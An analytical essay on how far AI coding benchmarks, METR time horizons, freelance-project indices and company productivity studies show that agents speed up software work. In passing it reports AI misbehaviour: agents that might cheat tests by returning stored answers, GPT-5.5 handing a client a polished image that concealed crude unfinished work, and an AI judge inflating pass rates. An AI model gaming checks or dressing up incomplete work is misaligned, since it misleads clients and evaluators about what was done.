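SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A person had already fixed each issue, and the project had merged the fix. The agent gets the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. An automatic grader then runs tests on the result, and the pass rate is the share of fixes that pass. Many of these jobs are small. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined part of the benchmark, in which the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

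METR's own tasks can be much longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work, describes one that takes a human specialist about eight hours: speeding up a Python program by using a graphics chip. The agent generally gets the same instructions and tools as the human. It has to find the slow calculations and rewrite them so that the chip can do many at once, without changing the program's answers. A script can check the work automatically by comparing the answers and timing the run. METR runs the agent six times on each task, then looks through the runs for cheating, which here might be a program that returns stored answers instead of calculating them.

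An agent that passes has written code, without help, that works in the cases the tests cover. This is direct evidence for claim 1, that writing code has become cheap. It is weaker evidence for claim 2, because the people who described the fault and wrote the tests were mostly programmers, and the clinic's receptionist would have neither the description nor the tests. Claim 3 is about software that people use and change for years, whereas these tasks end when the tests pass. Pass rates also can't establish what programmers will earn.

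### The length of task a model completes half the time

A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The agent usually works several times faster than the person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

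METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figure for 80% success as 25 minutes. Together these make *b* about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 27% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% horizons and doesn't publish them. Still, a company that needs correct payslips shouldn't treat 2 hours 17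 minutes as the amount of work it can safely hand over.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group. Someone who can recognize the first group in advance will get much better results than the average suggests.

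The professionals METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average, but they were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the codebase would probably need less time, so a two-hour horizon would cover less than two hours of that person's work.

### METR's update of November 2026

| Model | 50% time horizon | When METR added it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | April 2025 |
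| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | November 2026 |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The figure for Opus 4.5 appears in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher who worked on the measure.

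By February 2026, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Cotra reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, and four reliably. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks available, researchers can't tell how much further it could go. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

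METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements from a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. METR's first paper had found a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold a year. In January, Cotra had estimated that the horizon at the end of 2026 would most likely be 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

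Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, citing MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task has an answer key that a program could use, so people have to mark the work, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

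Outside analysts have checked how much the horizons depend on METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a horizon of 12 hours could really be about 5 or about 28 if METR's timings were off by as much as individual people's times differ. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend is good evidence of fast progress, but a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

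### Tasks chosen because a program can mark them

METR chose most of its software tasks because their results could be checked automatically. The benchmark therefore favors the kind of work that companies train models on most effectively, since reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and needs a way to recognize them.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR (2026) noted in January that none involved going back and forth with a person. It had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests on it.

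*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about real work at the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies used different tasks and the extrapolations relied on a separate index of AI ability, so the ratios don't measure an error in METR's tests. But they are a good reason not to read a horizon of a week as a week of an employee's work.

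### Paid projects from the freelance market

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the company Scale AI built a benchmark from jobs that clients had paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and video, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, Scale AI reports. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

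When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the July record as 16.1%. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best rate may well be higher now. Some of the rise came from a better setup. The agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the first one's work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

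One client sent a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 sent back an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. When the evaluators opened the 3D model the picture was supposed to show, they found crude, untextured shapes. Fable 5 did best of the three AI models on this project, but its work still wouldn't have passed as finished.

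The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which it tuned on older models until the judge's overall rate matched the human one. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them. But its inflated rates should worry anyone who plans to have one agent check another's payroll program because nobody in the company can.

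The Remote Labor Index is closer to claim 2 than a coding benchmark is, because the work starts from a client's brief and has to meet a client's standard. A rate of 15.8% is still far too low for a client to rely on. Cost is also a problem. If every attempt used Fable 5's full spending limit of $150 per project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the professionals charged a little under $600 per project on average. Attempts often cost less than the limit, but someone would also have to sort the good results from the bad.

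The overall rate probably understates what agents can do with software, because many of the projects involve 3D models, sound or video. The Center for AI Safety lists coding among the jobs that take people hours and current models minutes. It also found that longer projects weren't harder for the agents, so the idea behind METR's time horizon doesn't apply to this mixture of work. Even a high rate would cover only part of a profession's work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much of that work.

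### Complete programs and later changes

Agents sometimes do better on complete programs than their horizons suggest. Cotra mentions the browser and the C compiler of early 2026, which would have taken a person weeks or months, though neither was perfect. METR also had Opus 4.6 try to re-create two commercial card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*, as text programs. In all these cases, the agent had a very precise target. If it was unclear what a card should do, the original game provided the answer. The clinic's booking page has no original to consult, and the front desk may not remember the rule about flu vaccinations until autumn.

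One-off tests also miss what happens when changes build on each other. In SWE-bench Verified, every attempt starts from a codebase that people have kept in order, and the agent's fix is thrown away after marking. An agent that copies the same rule into five places loses no marks for it. In a real booking system, whoever changed that rule next would have to find all five copies, so the way the first change was made could cause the second to go wrong. A 90% pass rate on separate issues therefore doesn't predict how an agent would do over 50 successive changes to one program.

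### Code that passes the tests and maintainers refuse

Maintainers who expect to live with a change for years look for more than passing tests. In a March 2026 METR study, four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI. They worked on GitHub much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the code. METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

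The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed automatic grading.

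Some refusals were about style or a project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the code passed the tests but broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem. This may help explain why experienced developers slowed down when using AI in METR's early-2025 trial, even though the best models of the time could pass the tests on 40–52% of these issues without help. The developers had to bring the code up to their projects' standards.

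METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person would read the reviewer's comments and send a better version. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. There was weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was improving more slowly than the automatic score, but it disappeared when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time. The firmer finding is that some code passed the tests but was not fit to merge, and that it took a maintainer to tell the difference. Even code that maintainers accept can have faults that come to light only after it is merged.

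### Models that may have seen the answers

The fixes in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, so a model's training data may include them, and the model could then score well without being able to solve the problems itself. OpenAI argued on 23 February 2026 that this contamination, together with faults in the tests, had made the benchmark a poor measure of the best models (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

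Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI explains that programmers often wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. Contamination has the opposite effect, and a reader can't tell from the pass rate alone which effect is larger.

A company could also improve a score without seeing the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original measure relied on only a few tasks that took several hours, that many of these were cybersecurity contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A company that trained its model on similar contests could therefore lengthen the model's horizon without making it much better at ordinary programming. The post shows that this was possible but not that any company did it. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes memorized answers less likely but doesn't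 prevent training on similar problems.

### How long a hard benchmark stays hard

People who expect agents to take over more of the work can fairly reply that low scores haven't lasted. In 2021 OpenAI's first coding model got most of its short test problems wrong on the first attempt. By early 2025 models were being tested on repairs to real projects, and the best solved about half of SWE-bench Verified. A year later OpenAI no longer considered that benchmark a useful measure of the best models. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, most of its tasks took people eight hours or less. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR was already calling for harder ones. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose sixfold in about nine months.

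Contamination can't easily explain all of that. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges and the agents still improved quickly, so a critic who relies on a low score from last year is probably wrong about today's models. But agents that solve a benchmark can't necessarily do work it doesn't test. Better scores on separate issues wouldn't show whether the clinic's booking page will still work after ten years of changes.

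Models also look weaker in the newest comparison with ordinary office work than in coding benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability. Judging by past progress, a later model may well meet it within a year or two, but a company deciding who will look after its payroll this winter can only consider current models.

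## Why more code has not meant as much more software

Benchmarks measure how well agents do separate tasks, but a finished program takes several kinds of work, and the slower kinds limit how much it helps to speed up one of them. Fred Brooks made the best-known version of this point in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", which predicted that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

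### Brooks's argument

Brooks divided the difficulty of building software into two parts. The essential difficulty is working out what the program must do, what information it needs and how its rules fit together. The accidental difficulty is turning that design into something a computer can run. "Accidental" here means that it comes from the tools of the day, not that it happens by chance. At the clinic, the rule that two people may share a slot for flu vaccinations is part of the essential difficulty, while remembering how to write a date in JavaScript is part of the accidental difficulty.

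The argument has three premises:

1. Every program has some essential difficulty, which would remain even if writing the code took no effort.
2. New tools remove only accidental difficulty.
3. Accidental difficulty accounts for less than nine-tenths of the work.

It follows that no tool can make programmers ten times as productive. If accidental difficulty is a share *a* of the work, removing all of it leaves 1 − *a* of the work, so the same program can be finished 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if the share is one half and five times as fast if it is 80%. A tenfold gain would require a share of 90%.

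Brooks drew the second premise from history. High-level languages let programmers write something like "total = price + tax" instead of instructions for moving numbers around inside a processor, and Brooks credited them with making programmers at least five times as productive. But they did so by removing accidental difficulty, and each such advance left less of it to remove. Meanwhile, software such as a payroll system still had to follow rules that other people had made, often without much logic, and its users kept asking for changes.

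### Agents that also design and test

The second premise no longer holds in general. Brooks classed specification, design and the testing of the design as essential, and coding agents now do some of all three. The agent that repaired the clinic's double bookings made a small design decision when it chose a new database rule, and it narrowed the rule when a test failed. Brooks had allowed for something similar, suggesting that the AI systems of the 1980s might one day give inexperienced programmers the benefit of the best programmers' experience.

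The argument can hold without that premise, as long as some of the work stays slow. Suppose a booking page takes ten days: three for writing code, five for design and testing, and two for finding out what the front desk needs. A tool that removes only the coding cuts the job to seven days, a speedup of about 1.4 times. An agent that also halves the design and testing time cuts it to four and a half days, a speedup of about 2.2 times. Even if the agent did all the design and testing instantly, the two days spent talking to the front desk would limit the speedup to five times.

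These numbers are invented, but they show how the claim has changed. Brooks could treat the limit as a consequence of what software is. Someone who cites him in 2026 has to establish by measurement which work agents can't speed up and how much of it there is.

### The weak-link model

Economists make a related argument about production in general. When a product needs several inputs, a shortage of one limits how much the others can contribute. A bakery with only one oven can bake only so much bread, however much flour it has. Demirer and colleagues apply this weak-link model to software, where AI-written code is plentiful but human effort is scarce for all the work that has to be done on the code afterwards.

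The important number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Suppose that code and human work have equal weight, that coding output rises by a factor *g*, and that human input stays fixed. Total output then rises by a factor of

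[0.5 · *g*^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only an illustration. If coding output doubles, *g*^(−3) is one-eighth, the bracket equals 0.5625, and total output rises by a factor of about 1.21. A tenfold increase in coding output gives a factor of about 1.26, which is roughly the maximum for any increase.

The limit depends heavily on the elasticity, so a modest error in the estimate would change the conclusion a great deal. In the same calculation, output could at most double with an elasticity of 0.5 or rise eightfold with one of 0.75. With an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit.

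The formula also assumes that people don't change how they spend their time, which is the simplification that matters most. A programmer who used to write code half the day and now leaves it to an agent can spend the whole day on design and review. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, uses a version of the model in which people divide their time in the most productive way. Keeping the elasticity at 0.25 and assuming that coding originally took half the day, the two versions compare as follows:

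| Coding becomes faster by a factor of | Output if other work gets the same hours | Output if people move their hours freely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 2.03 |
| any amount | at most 1.26 | at most 2.52 |

A company where the same people write and review code might get results close to those in the right-hand column. The left-hand column is more realistic if only one overworked specialist can approve changes to the payroll software, because the time other programmers save doesn't give the specialist more time to review.

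### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Programmers often take up a new tool when starting a busy period, so simply comparing their output before and after would exaggerate the tool's effect. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted the tool but had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI in private. They then compared how far each developer's output had moved from its previous average.

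The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Level of output | Autocomplete tool | Agent alongside the programmer | Agent working alone | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
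| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

In total, developers made 180% more commits, nearly three times as many, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. These totals add together effects on different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Nobody observed one group of developers going through all three stages.

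Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the autocomplete column because an autocomplete tool acts only on lines of code, and people have to do everything above that level. The best fit gave output from the level below a weight of 0.75 and human effort a weight of 0.25, with the same elasticity of 0.25 at every step. Given 228% more lines, the formula gives about 54% more files, then 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. These are close to the measured figures, but a formula with two adjustable numbers should come fairly close to five points that mostly decline.

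With these weights, the fitted model predicts that even unlimited code would raise releases by only a little over 9%. The measured increase was 10% for autocomplete tools, slightly above that limit, but 20% for agents working alongside programmers. The most likely explanation, and the one Demirer and colleagues give, is that besides writing code, agents put together commits and prepare pull requests, so part of their help comes after some of the bottlenecks.

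The release figures have their own weaknesses. The gain was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but the estimates for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own supervised agent were close to zero. The tools attracted different kinds of developers, so the gap may have little to do with the products. The calculation also left out developers with no releases in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. It therefore excludes people who published a first program thanks to an agent, who are the people claim 2 is about.

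Programmers may adopt tools when they are busy, but that can't explain the whole increase in commits. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made about 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for programmers working alongside agents. Even if busy periods accounted for the entire Docker effect, most of the increase with agents would remain.

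A count of releases may also miss improvements within each one. If the clinic's supplier publishes one update a month, an agent could triple the number of new features without changing the number of releases. But the same researchers' app store data show no sign of a large hidden gain, since the number of new apps increased but total use of them did not.

### Finished work inside companies

Public projects on GitHub include a lot of hobby work, and their maintainers can publish whenever they like. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) instead studied 718 companies, using data from Jellyfish, whose product tracks the work of engineering teams. The data covered some 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and Jira tickets. A Jira ticket describes a piece of work, such as "let patients cancel online", and the study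 counts a ticket as resolved when the work reaches users.

Because the companies adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use a difference-in-differences design, comparing adopters with companies that hadn't yet adopted the tools. The comparison is fair if both groups would have developed in the same way without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing often depended on how long legal and security departments took to approve a purchase, which has little to do with how fast a company was growing. That is plausible, although a company that speeds up its approvals may also be speeding up other work.

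After companies adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. Earlier AI assistants had smaller effects, and only a 9% rise in commits was clearly distinguishable from chance. The gains from agents are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a company that had adopted the tools, including people who never opened them.

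The numbers of resolved tickets and of completed projects and features rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from no change. The estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%, but they are consistent with the equal-weights example, in which 30% more code would raise output by about 11%. So Chen and Stratton have good evidence that finished work grew much less than code did, but they can't tell a complete bottleneck from a partial one.

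Microsoft's experience in early 2026 is consistent with this pattern. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers after Microsoft offered them Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that a programmer runs by typing commands. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted through the four months of the study. Most had already had other forms of Copilot for years, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

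All of these pull requests were merged, which is evidence against the idea that agents only produce code that gets stuck in review. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. Microsoft also owns one of the two products. And engineers chose for themselves whether to use the agents. Their odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high if over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it, so the tools may have spread first through teams that differed in other ways.

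Some of the benefit could also come from work these studies don't count. In a survey of people who had attended an internal event about the tools, one Microsoft developer described using them to update documentation, try out app ideas and make small tools for the team. Little of that work would close a customer's ticket, but it might save colleagues time.

### Code review as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton traced the gap between code and finished work to code review. After companies adopted agents, more code came in for review, and each change seemed to need more attention. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the submitted changes needed revision.

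In Demirer and colleagues' model, useful output at a given stage is the smaller of the amount the AI produces and the amount people can check. Suppose agents working on the payroll produce 40 changes a day, and the only person who understands holiday pay can check three an hour for four hours a day, so 12 changes get through. Doubling the agents' output to 80 would only lengthen the queue. If a better agent writes changes that take half as long to check, 24 get through, even if the agent is no faster.

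Not every team waits for a colleague to review each change. In Hua's sample, most pull requests had no approval from anyone but the submitter. Letting programmers merge their own changes removes one bottleneck, but errors a colleague would have caught may then reach customers.

Awan (2026) tested whether agents make code reviewers careless, in a study for ESEM, a software engineering research conference. It followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects with no visible agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the changes to wider trends in how people review code. Some of the comparison projects may have used AI without leaving traces, so part of the trend could still come from AI.

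The changes that Awan did link to agents were mostly good. Pull request descriptions became about 77% longer, and testing improved a little on all three of the study's measures. The longer descriptions may help reviewers or only add to their reading.

Chen and Stratton found that reviews got slower in companies, while Awan found that they got faster in public projects. Both findings can be right, because a company with paying customers has more reason to hold up a doubtful change than a volunteer does. Faster review isn't necessarily better. If the payroll specialist approves 40 changes a day by barely reading them, the queue disappears, but the rule for paying people who leave mid-month may be wrong.

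### Why the bottleneck may not last

The data behind both large studies of output end in March 2026, and the agents have improved a lot since. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that such improvements matter. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the increase in commits held fairly steady for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The developers hadn't suddenly become more experienced, so the new model is the likelier cause. On GitHub, agents' share of first drafts more than doubled between March and September 2026. The 12% limit on completed tickets describes those companies during that period, not what agents can do now.

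A completed ticket is also a rough unit of work. "Fix the spelling on the booking page" and "let patients cancel online" each count as one. If programmers with agents take on larger jobs, the number of tickets could stay the same while customers get more. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a program to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer, and found no increase in the average predicted length. Tickets therefore probably haven't become much larger. But the check can't detect improvements in how well a feature is made, or a useful tool that somebody built in an afternoon without opening a ticket.

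The most serious objection is that AI can also do the review. An agent can already read a pull request, run the tests and look for mistakes, all without tiring. If people could safely rely on those checks, each reviewer could handle more changes, and the bottleneck would move to whatever work people still had to do. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to keep moving, and think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as it does.

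How far AI can take over review depends on whether an AI reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI author. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as human judges did, which is evidence against leaving approval to a model. A newer reviewer might do much better on faults that are visible in the code. But it would still approve the change that blocked the clinic's flu vaccinations unless somebody had told it about the vaccinations, so finding out what the nurse needs could remain slow even after review becomes fast.

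### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence that a bottleneck can ease comes from Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged an average of eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues that such a large increase is hard to explain if the elasticity is as low as 0.25. If extra code were nearly useless without more human work, sensible researchers would have moved most of their time to that other work. At an elasticity of 0.3, code output could then have risen eightfold only if agents had made coding about 114 times as fast, with researchers spending only 3.5% of their time on it.

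Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. He also concludes that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive overall. This is Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time, but Kwa admits that they may write some because it is fun. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, as when METR staff redid a project's whole statistical method for a single check. If AI-written code is also nearly twice as long as it needs to be, the estimate falls to about two.

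The GitHub developers who worked alongside agents also changed more than eight times as many lines of code as before, but they published only 20% more releases. A count of Anthropic's code therefore can't establish how much more its researchers achieved.

METR has since tried to measure the results of the research directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of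 the current acceleration.

If that is right, AI is speeding up the entire chain of research, from an idea to a better model, and not just the writing of code. The formula with the 26% limit could not produce a doubling. But Anthropic's researchers can move their hours to other work, and they also use AI for more than coding, so the result doesn't contradict the general idea that slow steps hold back fast ones. It is strong evidence against treating 26% as a fixed limit on software development.

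The evidence has large gaps. The main published estimate, 1.9 times the earlier pace, comes from an index of benchmark scores and has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, which suits agents. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

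METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't examine how METR dealt with the weak-link argument.

To double the pace of research, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra roughly calculates that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report being about twelve times as fast, which roughly agrees, but people's estimates of their own speed have been badly wrong before. Cotra works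 at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli looks at the computing power researchers use to test ideas. A company would have good reason to expand that once its researchers got faster. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. To double progress with the same computing power, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive, but if computing power also doubled, they would only have to become twice as productive. After allowing for growth in the computing power used to test ideas, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

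Computing power is an unusual bottleneck because a company with enough money can buy more of it. A payroll company can't as easily hire a second specialist who has spent ten years learning its customers' holiday rules. It could train somebody, or have the specialist write the rules down for an agent to follow, but both would first take up the specialist's time.

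## The argument from missing software, and the surge that followed

The amount of finished software may grow more slowly than the amount of code, but it should still grow if AI tools help a great deal. In September 2025 Mike Judge looked for that growth in public charts of new releases and found none. He concluded in *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025) that the claims for AI coding tools were wrong. Judge thought that if so many developers had become so productive, there should at least be plenty of shovelware, which is software that people turn out in bulk with little care for quality.

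### Judge's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI had made many developers several times as productive, they would be releasing far more software.
2. Charts of new releases are "flat at best".
3. So AI hasn't made many developers several times as productive.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first is weaker because it relies on several assumptions. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), who later repeated the argument with newer data, point out in *So where are all the AI apps?* that this premise assumes the world wants more software. It also assumes that developers publish what they make, that they have had time to finish it, and that no slow step, such as code review, delays it.

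Judge also wrote, "Nobody is shipping more than before." Charts of totals can't show that, because some developers may release more while others release less.

Judge had been an early fan of the tools and had recently told someone that AI made him about 25% faster. METR's first trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, made him doubt this. For each task, he began to estimate how long it would take by hand, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI, and record when he started and finished. After six weeks, he was a median of 21% slower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. He calculated that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down.

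That would have given him about four times as much data and roughly halved the margin of error. Judge noted that the 21% matched METR's result, but a number that could easily be due to chance is weak confirmation of another study. The experiment is better evidence against a large gain. Judge argued that if AI had doubled his speed, six weeks would have been enough to show it, which is plausible for one programmer's ordinary work with the tools of that summer.

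### When missing evidence counts against a claim

Missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that, if the claim were true, we would expect the evidence to have appeared by now where people have looked. If nobody complains about the clinic's new booking page on its first morning, for example, the clinic has learned very little. A month without complaints is more reassuring, unless patients have no way to complain.

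The same applies to a flat chart. Suppose the chart had a 90% chance of staying flat if AI made no difference, and an 80% chance if AI made a big difference but the good tools had only just arrived. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should respond to a flat chart by lowering the chance of a big difference only from 50% to about 47%. A year and a half later, the chance of a flat chart if AI made a big difference might be only 9%. If the chart were still flat then, the same person should lower the chance of a big difference from 50% to about 9%.

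Within days, the programmer Justin Searls replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools became useful. GitHub had launched Copilot's agent mode in late February, so the charts covered about two months of widely available agents. Searls added that only early adopters were using them. One manager had told him that no developer on a team with an unlimited budget for Anthropic's models had used the account all August.

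Whether the charts would show an effect depends on how many developers had adopted agents and how much more software they released as a result. If one developer in ten was releasing twice as much software, the total would have risen by 10%, which is easy to miss in a chart that already fluctuates. If the same tenth was releasing ten times as much, the total would have risen by 90%. The charts were therefore evidence against the most extravagant claims, provided that the extra software was of a kind people publish.

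They also had more than two years of data on the older tools. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, October 2026) later found that the growth of new Python packages had slowed from 26% annually before ChatGPT's release to 1% annually between the release and January 2025. Judge was therefore right that autocomplete tools and chatbots had produced no visible flood of software, but he was wrong to apply that conclusion to the agents that had just arrived.

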